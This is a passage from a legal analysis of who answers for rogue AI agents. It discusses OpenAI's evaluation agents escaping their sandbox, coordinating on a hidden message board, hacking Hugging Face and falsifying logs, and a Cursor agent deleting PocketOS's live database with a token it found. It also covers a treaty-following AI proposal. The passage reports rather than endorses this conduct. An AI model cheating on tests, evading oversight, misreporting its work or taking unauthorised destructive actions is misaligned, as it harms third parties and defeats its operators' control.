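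METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified weakness, and warned that any other approach would fail the test. But OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, and many agents looked for ways to cheat.

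Some of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning, which weighed the attack on Hugging Face being "arguably unauthorized" against the goal of finding a solution. The intrusion combines two of the four kinds of excess, because the agents broke through a restriction and used means that nobody at OpenAI had planned for.

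### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The agents had been getting round their restrictions for weeks before they reached Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff had seen some of it. The dates come from the technical report:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission and left each other messages on an internal service that supplied them with software | An internal team noticed an agent using the messages, and some of the internet access |
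| 27 June | Used the same service as a message board and as a route through OpenAI's network | An alert led staff to the ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found that it was compromised, shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Started new ExploitGym runs | OpenAI resumed the evaluations after repairs |
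| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to stop the ExploitGym runs |

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its part public on 21 July.

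### The scale of the intrusion

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. METR counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board in July and about 700 that joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

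An early account, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, assumed that the agents were after the answers to the test. METR, which had the agents' transcripts, concluded that they were more interested in how the test was scored. The agents had already found a way to work out the flags, but they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, so they looked for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, and the break-in could not have improved any agent's result.

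### Does any state answer?

Probably none of the attribution rules makes the United States responsible for the agent's conduct. OpenAI is a private company, so it is not a state organ under Article 4. Article 5 would require a law giving OpenAI governmental authority, and OpenAI exercises no such authority when it tests its own models. The test of complete dependence is not met either, because OpenAI is not a mere instrument of the government.

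Article 8 would apply only if American officials had instructed, directed or controlled the intrusion. The accounts by OpenAI and METR describe an internal company test that involved no officials. Even if an agency had commissioned the test, a request to measure what a model can do is not an order to enter Hugging Face, and the claimant would have to show that the intrusion was incidental to the agency's request.

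The United States has not adopted the agents' conduct under Article 11 either. Several American states are investigating OpenAI, and California is suing it. Under international law, a federal country's regional authorities count as its organs, so these actions are evidence against adoption.

That leaves a territorial state's duty to take reasonable care, which Albania breached in Corfu Channel. A claim on that basis would also need an injured foreign state, and Hugging Face is an American company. Australia might be a better claimant, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that a complaint against OpenAI also lists a hack of Australian government websites by OpenAI's agents. But Australia would find it just as hard to attribute that hack to the United States.

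### Setting the task and holding the switch

The three tests give quite different results if OpenAI takes the place of the state. Suppose first that the agents are outsiders, like the contras, and that Hugging Face has to prove effective control.

Its best argument is that OpenAI started every agent, chose every task and could end every run. That gave OpenAI more control over the agents than the United States ever had over the contras.

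But in *Nicaragua* the potential to control a force was not enough. OpenAI had that potential throughout and did not use it against the intrusion. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or approved any step of the attack, and the company says the agents took actions "that no human directed". METR found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It does not know why, but suspects an outside process ended them. Unless a person ended those runs because of the attack, the stoppage shows only that OpenAI's systems could stop the agents.

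Hugging Face might define the operation more broadly, as the whole evaluation. OpenAI was certainly running the evaluation, and the intrusion happened during it. But it is doubtful that the intrusion was an integral part of the evaluation. The agents' task was to attack a program inside the sandbox, and they left the sandbox to break into Hugging Face's servers, which were not part of the task.

Hugging Face could also rely on OpenAI's instructions without proving control, if the intrusion was incidental to the mission. On the narrow reading it was not, because no task required the intrusion and it could not have helped. On the broad reading, which covers whatever an agent does to complete its task, the answer depends on what the task was. The agents were pursuing the task if it was to get a passing score, but not if it was to show whether a model could use a particular weakness, because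 cheating defeated that purpose. The second description fits the instructions better, because they ruled out other approaches.

The claim would therefore probably fail under the effective control test. It might have succeeded if OpenAI's staff had been following the agents' work closely and deciding hour by hour which agents should continue. Their role would then have been more like that of the naval officer who directs a boarding party by radio.

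### Were the agents an organised group?

The overall-control test looks much easier to satisfy, because OpenAI trained the models, set the tasks and supplied the computers, which is far more than financing and equipping the agents.

The test applies only to organised groups, however, and OpenAI gave neither the specific instructions nor the later approval that the ICTY required for individuals. So it matters whether 700 agents that had met on a message board were a group in the ICTY's sense or merely a large number of individuals. METR and OpenAI supply evidence for both views:

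| What the ICTY looked for | Signs of a group | Signs of a loose crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and command | One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed its work further down | Different agents took the lead once the attack on Hugging Face began |
| Rules | Agents had agreed signals for holding, vetoing or stopping an action | Some complained that others had ignored their requests to pause |
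| Obedience | Of 533 agents active on the board, over 90% joined the attack | Some refused on ethical grounds, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data |
| Outward symbols | Agents called themselves a "swarm" or "collective" and began their messages with the same letters | Any agent that found the board could join |

Some of the evidence points to more than ordinary teamwork. Coordinating agents appointed recruiters, which persuaded other agents to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help everyone else. A crowd rarely gets its members to make such sacrifices. However, METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and it warns that these readers may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

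The agents were probably organised enough. Militias also quarrel, change leaders and lose members, and the ICTY did not require perfect discipline. The group lasted only a few days, but in that time it divided a complicated attack among hundreds of members.

But organisation mattered to the ICTY because a state can direct a group's members through its leaders, and OpenAI had no such relationship with the coordinating agents. It did not know that they were coordinating anything, and it had designed the test so that no group would exist. Overall control requires the same body to be both organised and supervised. That seems not to have been the case here, because OpenAI supervised the agents as isolated individuals and not as the group they formed.

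Hugging Face could answer that an army does not stop being a state's army because the soldiers choose their own officers. Every member of the group was OpenAI's throughout. This is a good argument that the agents belonged to OpenAI, but it does not show that OpenAI helped to plan or supervise what the group did. The rule for organs therefore fits the argument more naturally than either control test.

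### The agents as part of the company

If the agents have the position of soldiers or officials, Hugging Face's case is simple. Under the ultra vires rule, OpenAI would answer for what they did in their official capacity, even against instructions. They were taking a test OpenAI had set, on computers it had provided, and its staff had switched off the usual filters. The sandbox would not change attribution, just as a counter-order from the officers' superiors would not have changed it in Caire.

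OpenAI would answer for the intrusion from the first server onward, and for smaller incidents around it, no matter when it learned of the danger. On 26 May, for example, agents used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's platform. In July they also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service.

OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were gathering access and information for the collective. That is probably the nearest an AI agent has come to acting in a private capacity. But these agents still used OpenAI's means for everything they did, and in Caire the use of official means was enough to make the state responsible.

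The other feature resembles hijacking. One agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's system but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. If an outsider had posted the message, OpenAI could have argued that somebody else had taken over its agent. But both agents were OpenAI's, so the case is more like a soldier obeying an unlawful order from another soldier in the same army.

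The rule also spares the victim from having to prove facts that are hard to establish. Hugging Face could see an automated attacker in its records but could not tell whose it was. METR learned about the agents' reasoning because OpenAI invited it to investigate and gave it the transcripts. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it.

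METR also found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which agents had made the log show something other than what happened. These were small and obvious tests, and METR saw no sign that agents had hidden anything important from it in this way, but could not rule that out. A claimant who has to prove control over particular steps depends on such logs, but under the ultra vires rule Hugging Face would need to show only that the agents were OpenAI's and were doing its work, which OpenAI has said itself.

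### The decision of 27 June

If OpenAI instead answers only for its own lack of care, its position is like Albania's. The company's network corresponds to Albania's territorial waters, and the agents correspond to whoever laid the mines.

On 27 June the staff who followed up on the alert found that agents in a closed test were talking to each other and using an internal service to move through the network. They advised that the run could continue. OpenAI's own report records what its staff knew and decided, so nobody would have to infer their knowledge as the judges did in Corfu Channel.

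In its defence, OpenAI could point out that the run its staff let continue in June was not the one that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also shut down the compromised service on 5 July, repaired it, and told its maker about the flaw before restarting the tests. The agents then escaped through a different weakness, which nobody had known about. The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered.

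The last answer is the weakest, because an internal team at OpenAI had noticed the message board in May and the on-call staff knew about it in June. A state could hardly defend itself by saying that its lookouts had seen the minelayers but had not told the minister. Similarly, OpenAI knew about the board if a company's knowledge includes what its employees learn in the course of their work.

That the weakness was new is a better defence, though its strength depends on how one describes the danger. Nobody could have foreseen that particular escape, but after 27 June it was easy to foresee that agents in this test would look for ways out, and after 5 July that they could find them. The drone that added lorries to its targets raised the same problem, and here the company had seen its agents do something very similar only days before.

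For that reason, the decision to resume on 7 July may be harder to defend than the decision of 27 June. OpenAI already had software that monitored many of its agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. A cautious company would probably have switched it on, or waited until somebody had worked out what the agents had been doing. OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post published with it says they "should have". Only the second wording comes close to admitting a failure of care, and a judge would have to give both less weight because they were written with hindsight.

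Hugging Face would also have to show that proper care would have prevented its losses. Bosnia failed on this point, but OpenAI has supplied some evidence that would help Hugging Face. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If staff had stopped the runs then, the intrusion would not have happened. This estimate does not settle causation, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident to recognise this kind of behaviour. Hugging Face would need to show that the version available in early July would also have given enough warning.

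Stopping the agents on 19 July did not help Hugging Face, which had locked them out six days earlier. OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, although on 27 June they had established that the alert was real.

Other deployers now have less excuse for being surprised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, describes Anthropic models that reached the open internet during testing and breached other organisations. AISI's agent began its unsanctioned activity on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, which left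 little time to redesign a test. But a deployer that ran a similar test months later without monitoring would struggle to call the danger unforeseeable.

### Where a company differs from a state

The ultra vires rule gives the clearest answer to the case but fits a company least well. A company has no organs in this sense, and no rule of international law makes the software on its servers an organ. Private law, which would govern a claim by Hugging Face, has its own rules on when a business is responsible for what it puts into operation.

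Kearney and Hambro base the rule on the fact that the state supplies the means of doing harm. That reasoning still applies to OpenAI, which gave its agents computing power and removed the usual filters. Hugging Face had no say in either decision.

Bedjaoui's argument about evidence applies less well here, because an American court can order a company to produce its records. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported on 4 August that fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach. Alabama's attorney general served the company with a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence, later that month, according to Gold (2026), in *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. California's did the same, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports. If claimants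 can get the logs this way, a rule that makes the logs irrelevant is less necessary.

### The lawsuits so far

Two lawsuits in San Francisco take different approaches to OpenAI's responsibility. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first on 29 September. The group accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law against hacking. It wants the court to bar the company and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, but does not ask for damages. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit".

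The complaint states that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", which is close to the reasoning of Article 7. LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. The effect is similar to the rejection of Mexico's defence in Youmans, but narrower. The law removes only that defence, and the claimant must still establish that the defendant is liable.

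California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

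Bonta's case is closer to due diligence, because it concerns what OpenAI knew and failed to do. The warnings of May and June are therefore likely to matter more to his case than to LASST's. The company's reply might also help California in one respect, since OpenAI could have prepared for a danger that every laboratory has identified.

Neither suit seeks compensation for Hugging Face, which is not a party to LASST's case, and the reports of the two suits mention no settlement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI in July for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences and for the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI has since published many of those details.

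## The PocketOS deletion: what private law says of deployers

OpenAI had trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but most companies use agents that other firms built, so several businesses can be involved in one accident. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Private law governs such losses, mainly through contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs). Courts were already deciding private-law cases about disobedient employees decades before Youmans.

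### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the company's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted on 25 April, the day after the deletion. PocketOS was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. This required a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

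Crane had created the token to manage web addresses. He writes that Railway never warned him the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. Railway stored the backups on the same volume, so they were lost too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) that PocketOS had its data back by 30 April. A claim by the rental firms would therefore probably concern lost business and emergency work more than lost records.

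Crane says the agent violated explicit safety rules, and he published the explanation it gave when he asked why. But the main rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the program coders use to track changes to their files. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the agent did something worse than the rule was meant to prevent without clearly breaking its wording. It also quoted an order never to guess, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. If this one is accurate, the agent broke the order not to guess and was mistaken about what the deletion would affect.

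Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, argues that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. The token did allow the deletion, but nobody had given the agent the token for this task. The customs ministry's agent did much the same when it logged in with a password from an old email.

### Whom could the rental firms sue?

Four companies had a part in the deletion, and each could point to another:

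| Company | Its part | A defence it might raise |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Set the agent to work, kept the token where the agent could find it, and had no recent backup elsewhere | The agent ignored its rules, and Railway had not explained the token |
| Cursor | Made the tool that let the model run commands, and advertised guardrails against destructive ones | PocketOS decided what the tool could reach |
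| Anthropic | Trained the model | It supplied a general-purpose model and did not connect it to Railway |
| Railway | Carried out the deletion without confirmation, and kept the backups with the data | The command came with a valid token |

Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway, and says he has contacted lawyers. He is one party to a possible dispute, and the rental firms' most obvious claim is against his own company, because they pay it.

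The firms' claim against PocketOS would depend first on the contract. If PocketOS promised that the service would be available, it broke that promise when the database disappeared, whatever the cause. If it promised only to take reasonable care, the firms would have to show that PocketOS was careless. A clause limiting damages could matter more than either promise. PocketOS could then try to recover its own losses from Cursor or Railway under its contracts with them.

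The rental firms probably have no contract with the other three companies, so they would have to sue in tort. Common-law courts have long been reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss, without injury or property damage, and it is unsettled whether deleting data counts as property damage.

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, examines how far the ordinary rules cover such cases. The group of English lawyers wrote this statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body chaired by a senior judge, which published the final version in July 2026. It does not bind any court, and an American court would probably hear a dispute about PocketOS, but it covers doctrines that English and American law largely share. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a member of the expert group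 behind the statement, reports its conclusion that contract will usually decide who bears the loss within a supply chain, and that AI poses no special difficulty for contract law.

### Actual and apparent authority

A human agent's disobedience sometimes excuses the principal. Suppose a clerk at a rental counter may give discounts of up to 10% but offers a customer 20%. The clerk has no actual authority to do this, because actual authority covers only what the firm has expressly or implicitly allowed. If agency law recognized only actual authority, the firm could refuse the larger discount.

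Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a private instruction does not protect a principal whose own conduct led an outsider to believe that the agent had authority. A firm that puts a clerk at the counter therefore usually cannot rely on a limit that the customer had no reason to suspect.

This helps the rental firms very little, because they never dealt with the agent. Railway dealt with it when Railway's system accepted a command that carried PocketOS's token. If PocketOS sued, Railway could argue that a customer who leaves a token in a file presents whoever uses it as authorised. PocketOS would reply that it had created the token to manage web addresses, and that Railway had given the token wider powers.

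In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the victim did rely on a machine. A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight, although another page of the site gave the correct rule, that he could not. Air Canada in effect argued before a British Columbia small-claims tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Whittaker reports a similar position in the British statement, that a business will generally be liable if it held out a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. *Moffatt* differs from a case in which an agent does something its owner has forbidden, because the chatbot only gave wrong information.

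The tribunal did not need to treat the chatbot as Air Canada's agent, and many lawyers think no AI system can be one. Agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent takes on duties of loyalty and may have to compensate people it misleads about its authority. Software cannot consent in the legal sense, and it owns nothing from which to pay compensation. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law instead describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, a malfunction has the same legal consequences as the failure of any other instrument, even if nobody anticipated it. Denying that the software is an agent therefore does not free the company that uses it from responsibility. Gaeta similarly treats an autonomous weapon as a tool.

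### The bus driver and the conductor

Vicarious liability is the private-law rule most like Article 7. It makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was not at fault.

Two cases about the same London bus company show how disobedience affects liability under this rule. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company had given its drivers a card forbidding them to obstruct other buses. A driver pulled across the path of a rival bus and overturned it. The company had to pay because he was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. In *Beard v. London General Omnibus Company* (1900), a conductor injured someone while driving a bus to turn it round. The company did not have to pay, because driving was not part of a conductor's job.

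An employer can therefore avoid liability by limiting what the job is, but not by giving orders about how to do it. Limpus matches Youmans quite closely. Beard is less favourable to victims than Caire, where it was enough that the officers used means their position gave them. A conductor in uniform, driving the company's bus to help the company, might well have met that test.

If a junior engineer at PocketOS had deleted the volume, the case would resemble Limpus. The engineer would have been trying to fix a problem in an assigned task, on the company's systems and for its benefit. The company could argue that the job was confined to the test environment, but the engineer would have believed the volume was part of that environment, and an employee who makes a mistake in doing a job is normally still doing that job.

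Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the British statement rules out vicarious liability for an AI tool, because a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable. Unlike an engineer, an AI agent cannot be liable, so PocketOS would not be vicariously liable for it. PocketOS could still be liable for a human employee who used the agent carelessly, for example by giving it access to the wrong files.

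International law does not have this obstacle. When a soldier's act is attributed to a state, any obligation it breaches is the state's own, so the claimant need not show that the soldier was personally liable. An AI agent's lack of legal personality is therefore a greater obstacle to an employer's liability than to attribution under Article 7.

Private law avoids this obstacle in some relationships by imposing non-delegable duties, which leave the party who owes them liable even if somebody else does the work badly. Employers owe their staff a safe system of work, for example, and hospitals owe their patients safe treatment. The final version of the British statement extends this reasoning to AI. A hospital would probably be liable if an AI system harmed a patient the hospital had to protect, even if the hospital had not been careless in using the system. The system's disobedience would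 not excuse the hospital. A software supplier probably does not owe its business customers a duty of this kind, unless its contract creates something similar.

### Careless deployers

Negligence is the main claim available to a victim who has no contract and cannot rely on a special duty. The victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. The agent's disobedience is not a defence, because the claim concerns the deployer's own conduct, but it can affect what the deployer ought to have foreseen. Whittaker reports that Lavy and colleagues think developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm from an AI system that acts autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable.

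PocketOS had some evidence of care, since it used what Crane calls the best model the industry sells and had safety rules in its project settings. But a rule against destructive commands also shows that somebody had considered the risk that the model would run them. Crane argues that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the real protection has to be in the systems the model can reach. He is criticizing his suppliers, but a rental firm could quote him against PocketOS, which had relied on such instructions and had no recent backup elsewhere.

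He also lists earlier accidents with Cursor. He writes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug after an agent had deleted files and shut down running programs despite orders to do nothing. Those accidents make it hard for Cursor to argue that this one was unforeseeable. They would also count against PocketOS if a careful customer would have known about them.

Anthropic's liability is less clear. Under the British statement, the developer of a narrow application is likely to be liable, but the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances not liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Programmers pay for Anthropic's model, so its use in a coding tool was foreseeable. Anthropic's better argument would be that Cursor and PocketOS decided which commands the agent could run and which files it could open. But Pinsent Masons, a law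 firm, reads the statement as making developers more likely to be liable as their systems can do more without human input. The Castels drew the opposite conclusion from autonomy when they denied that a state answers for a weapon it does not control. In private law, more autonomy can instead move responsibility towards the developer.

Causation may be easier to prove than one might expect with several companies involved. Under the ordinary test, a defendant's carelessness caused the harm if the harm would not have happened but for that carelessness. Either a narrower token or a request for confirmation would probably have prevented the deletion, so more than one company's carelessness could count as a cause. The British statement also discusses a looser test, under which a careless party's material contribution to the damage may be enough. That test is meant for cases where no single contribution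 was necessary or sufficient, and the PocketOS deletion does not seem to be one of them. However, if PocketOS sued Railway or Cursor for negligence, a court could reduce the damages because of PocketOS's own carelessness.

Whittaker notes that the statement leaves open the position of general-purpose developers, the treatment of highly autonomous systems, and causation where nobody can reconstruct how the system reached a decision. The statement also excludes public authorities' use of AI, so it gives little help with a domestic claim against a body such as AISI.

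### New laws and a regulator's view

California's AB 316, which LASST is using against OpenAI, already rules out the defense that the AI acted on its own. The law, codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic all seem to fit that description. Railway may not, because it only stored the data and carried out the command.

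The law still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company that cannot argue that the agent acted on its own may therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The two arguments often describe the same event, but foreseeability has to be proved or disproved with evidence about tests, earlier accidents and access, whereas blaming the agent's autonomy would have ended the inquiry.

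European law goes further for consumers by removing the need to prove fault. Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product that injures someone, damages their property or destroys data they do not use for work. The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service, so the directive will cover some deployers.

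Under this directive, an agent's disobedience could help the victim, because an agent that crosses limits its maker promised it would respect looks defective. But a similar law in the rental firms' own country would not help them, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for work, such as the firms' booking records. English law is narrower still, because its strict product liability probably does not cover pure software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to review this.

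The main US federal statement so far is a set of remarks by Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to describing agents as independent actors. *A view from DC*, by Zweifel-Keegan, reports that he compared agents to ordinary tools, which people do not treat as the problem when they do what their users wanted. Ferguson added that when companies had claimed a system was beyond their control, the records later showed it carrying out instructions.

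Ferguson's comparison leaves out the hard case, which is a tool that does what someone told it not to do. Nobody had told the PocketOS agent to delete anything. Ferguson could answer that PocketOS had set the task and left the token within reach, but that argument, though sensible, is about care rather than following instructions. His remarks are also not law, as Brinsa points out. Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed an FTC case against the maker of an AI writing tool, arguing that a supplier is not liable merely because customers could misuse its product. Still, on 30 September, BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the FTC had begun an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers that AI laboratories' technology poses to consumers.

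Some American lawyers doubt that existing law is enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports uncertainty over whether the maker of a model or the business using it would pay. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to establish when no person chose the target. Gabriel Weil, a law professor in Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, and nobody would be liable. Two proposals in Congress would put more of the burden on developers. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would apply a standard of care, making developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make them responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

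### The closest rule for states

Private law resembles the ultra vires rule more than it resembles the other two rules of attribution. A bus company could not escape liability by pointing to the card that prohibited its driver's conduct, and a rental firm cannot hold a customer to a secret limit on discounts. AB 316 removes a similar excuse when the agent is a machine. None of these rules requires a claimant to prove the kind of control that the other two rules of attribution require.

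The best argument for comparing private law with the control tests is that a client is not usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence. PocketOS had, in a sense, hired its agent from outside. But a contractor is a separate business that the victim can sue and that can carry insurance. If a court treated the agent itself as the contractor, the victim could not sue it, because the agent is not a legal person.

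Private law differs from the ultra vires rule on fault. Suppose the token had given the agent access to the control system of a stranger's cold store, and the agent had switched off the cooling and spoiled the food. If a ministry had deployed the agent, Article 7 would attribute the act to the state however careful the ministry had been, and the only remaining question would be whether the state had breached an obligation. A private company that had tested the agent, restricted its access and monitored its work would probably owe the stranger nothing in negligence, because it had done what a careful deployer should. But the same company would have had to pay if an engineer on its staff had carelessly sent the command.

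## The treaty-following AI proposal: settling attribution in advance

The rules of attribution developed in response to human misconduct, and courts have to extend them to AI agents after the harm is done. States could instead agree in advance who will answer for an agent's actions. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025), a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build agents that obey their government except where an instruction would break a named treaty. Under the proposal, anything such an agent does would count as an act of the state that deployed it.

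### Agents that refuse

Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about what they call henchmen, agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to the law. Such an agent might break a treaty without an order because it judged that the breach would help its government. Other governments could not tell whether an official had ordered the breach, and many would assume that one had. A government that meant to keep its promise would struggle to prove that it did. Inspections could help, but states rarely let rivals look inside their military and intelligence systems.

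Suppose two states agree that their AI agents will not enter each other's power grids. An intelligence officer in one state asks an agent for a report on the other's electricity supply and suggests looking inside the grid's control software. A treaty-following agent would write the report from public sources and refuse to enter the software. If each state could check that the other had built its agents this way, it would have less need to inspect what those agents did. The agent would owe no duties under the treaty. The treaty's text would serve as a built-in limit on the agent's behaviour, much like the written principles AI companies already use in training.

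The treaty-following AI proposal accepts that today's agents are too unreliable for it. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack even after an express order not to. An agent designed to refuse treaty violations would probably sometimes fail to refuse too, and someone would then have to answer for the breach.

Maas and Olasunkanmi think the scheme could survive even if the law of attribution stayed unclear, because a state whose agents broke the treaty would still face political consequences. Its partners might stop complying, and its own voters might lose confidence in it. But that depends on others detecting the breach and tracing it to that state. A state would quickly notice if it didn't receive technology it was promised, but it might never learn whose agent caused its grid to fail.

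Unclear attribution also leaves a loophole that a clever agent could find. The agent might reason that it is not a subject of international law and does not legally act for a state, so the treaty binds only its government's human officials. Similarly, a company can reason that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds it only through domestic law. The proposal would close the loophole with a provision that names the models, or the individual copies, that the treaty covers.

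### Legal personhood and a new liability regime

Maas and Olasunkanmi reject settling attribution by making AI agents legal persons under international law, with duties of their own. They argue that states have not generally given that status even to companies, and that the bodies that do have it, such as international organisations, ultimately consist of people. Their better objection is that personhood would separate the agent from its state. A government could then blame the agent, as Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot, and a treaty meant to bind governments would lose its purpose.

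The paper gives more support to a new international liability regime for AI agents, but predicts that negotiations would take too long. That is a good reason not to wait for a general convention, but a weaker reason against adding a single clause to a treaty that states are already negotiating. The paper suggests several such clauses. For everything else, it relies on the existing Articles on State Responsibility.

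### Naming an agent as an organ

A state could give its agents some legal status under its domestic law and designate them as state organs, or empower them to exercise governmental authority. States have given legal status to ships, temples and idols, so nothing obvious prevents this. Article 7 would then attribute an agent's conduct to the state even if the agent disobeyed its instructions. Lawyers dispute whether a non-human can be an organ, but Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that an act of a state needs only "some" human action, such as deploying the agent or giving it a task.

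One route to settling attribution in advance depends on each state's own legislation, so the proposal recommends that the treaty itself confirm the AI agents' status. The proposal's preferred routes are the remaining ones, which require no change in domestic law.

### Dependence on computing power

An outside body counts as an organ of a state if it depends completely on that state and is merely its instrument. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that a state's AI agents meet this test because they exist only while the state supplies computing power and the state directs them by setting their goals. Of the routes to attribution that need no new law, this one would help victims most, because they would not have to prove that the state controlled each operation, and the agent's disobedience would not prevent attribution.

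The argument for dependence is strong, because an agent cannot act without a processor, whereas the contras kept fighting without military aid. But in *Nicaragua* even complete dependence was not enough to establish control. Someone can depend completely on an institution without acting on its behalf, as a patient on a ventilator depends on a hospital.

So the argument relies mainly on its other half, that the agent pursues only the goals its state sets. This is usually true, but when an agent exceeds its instructions, the state will say the agent was pursuing a different goal.

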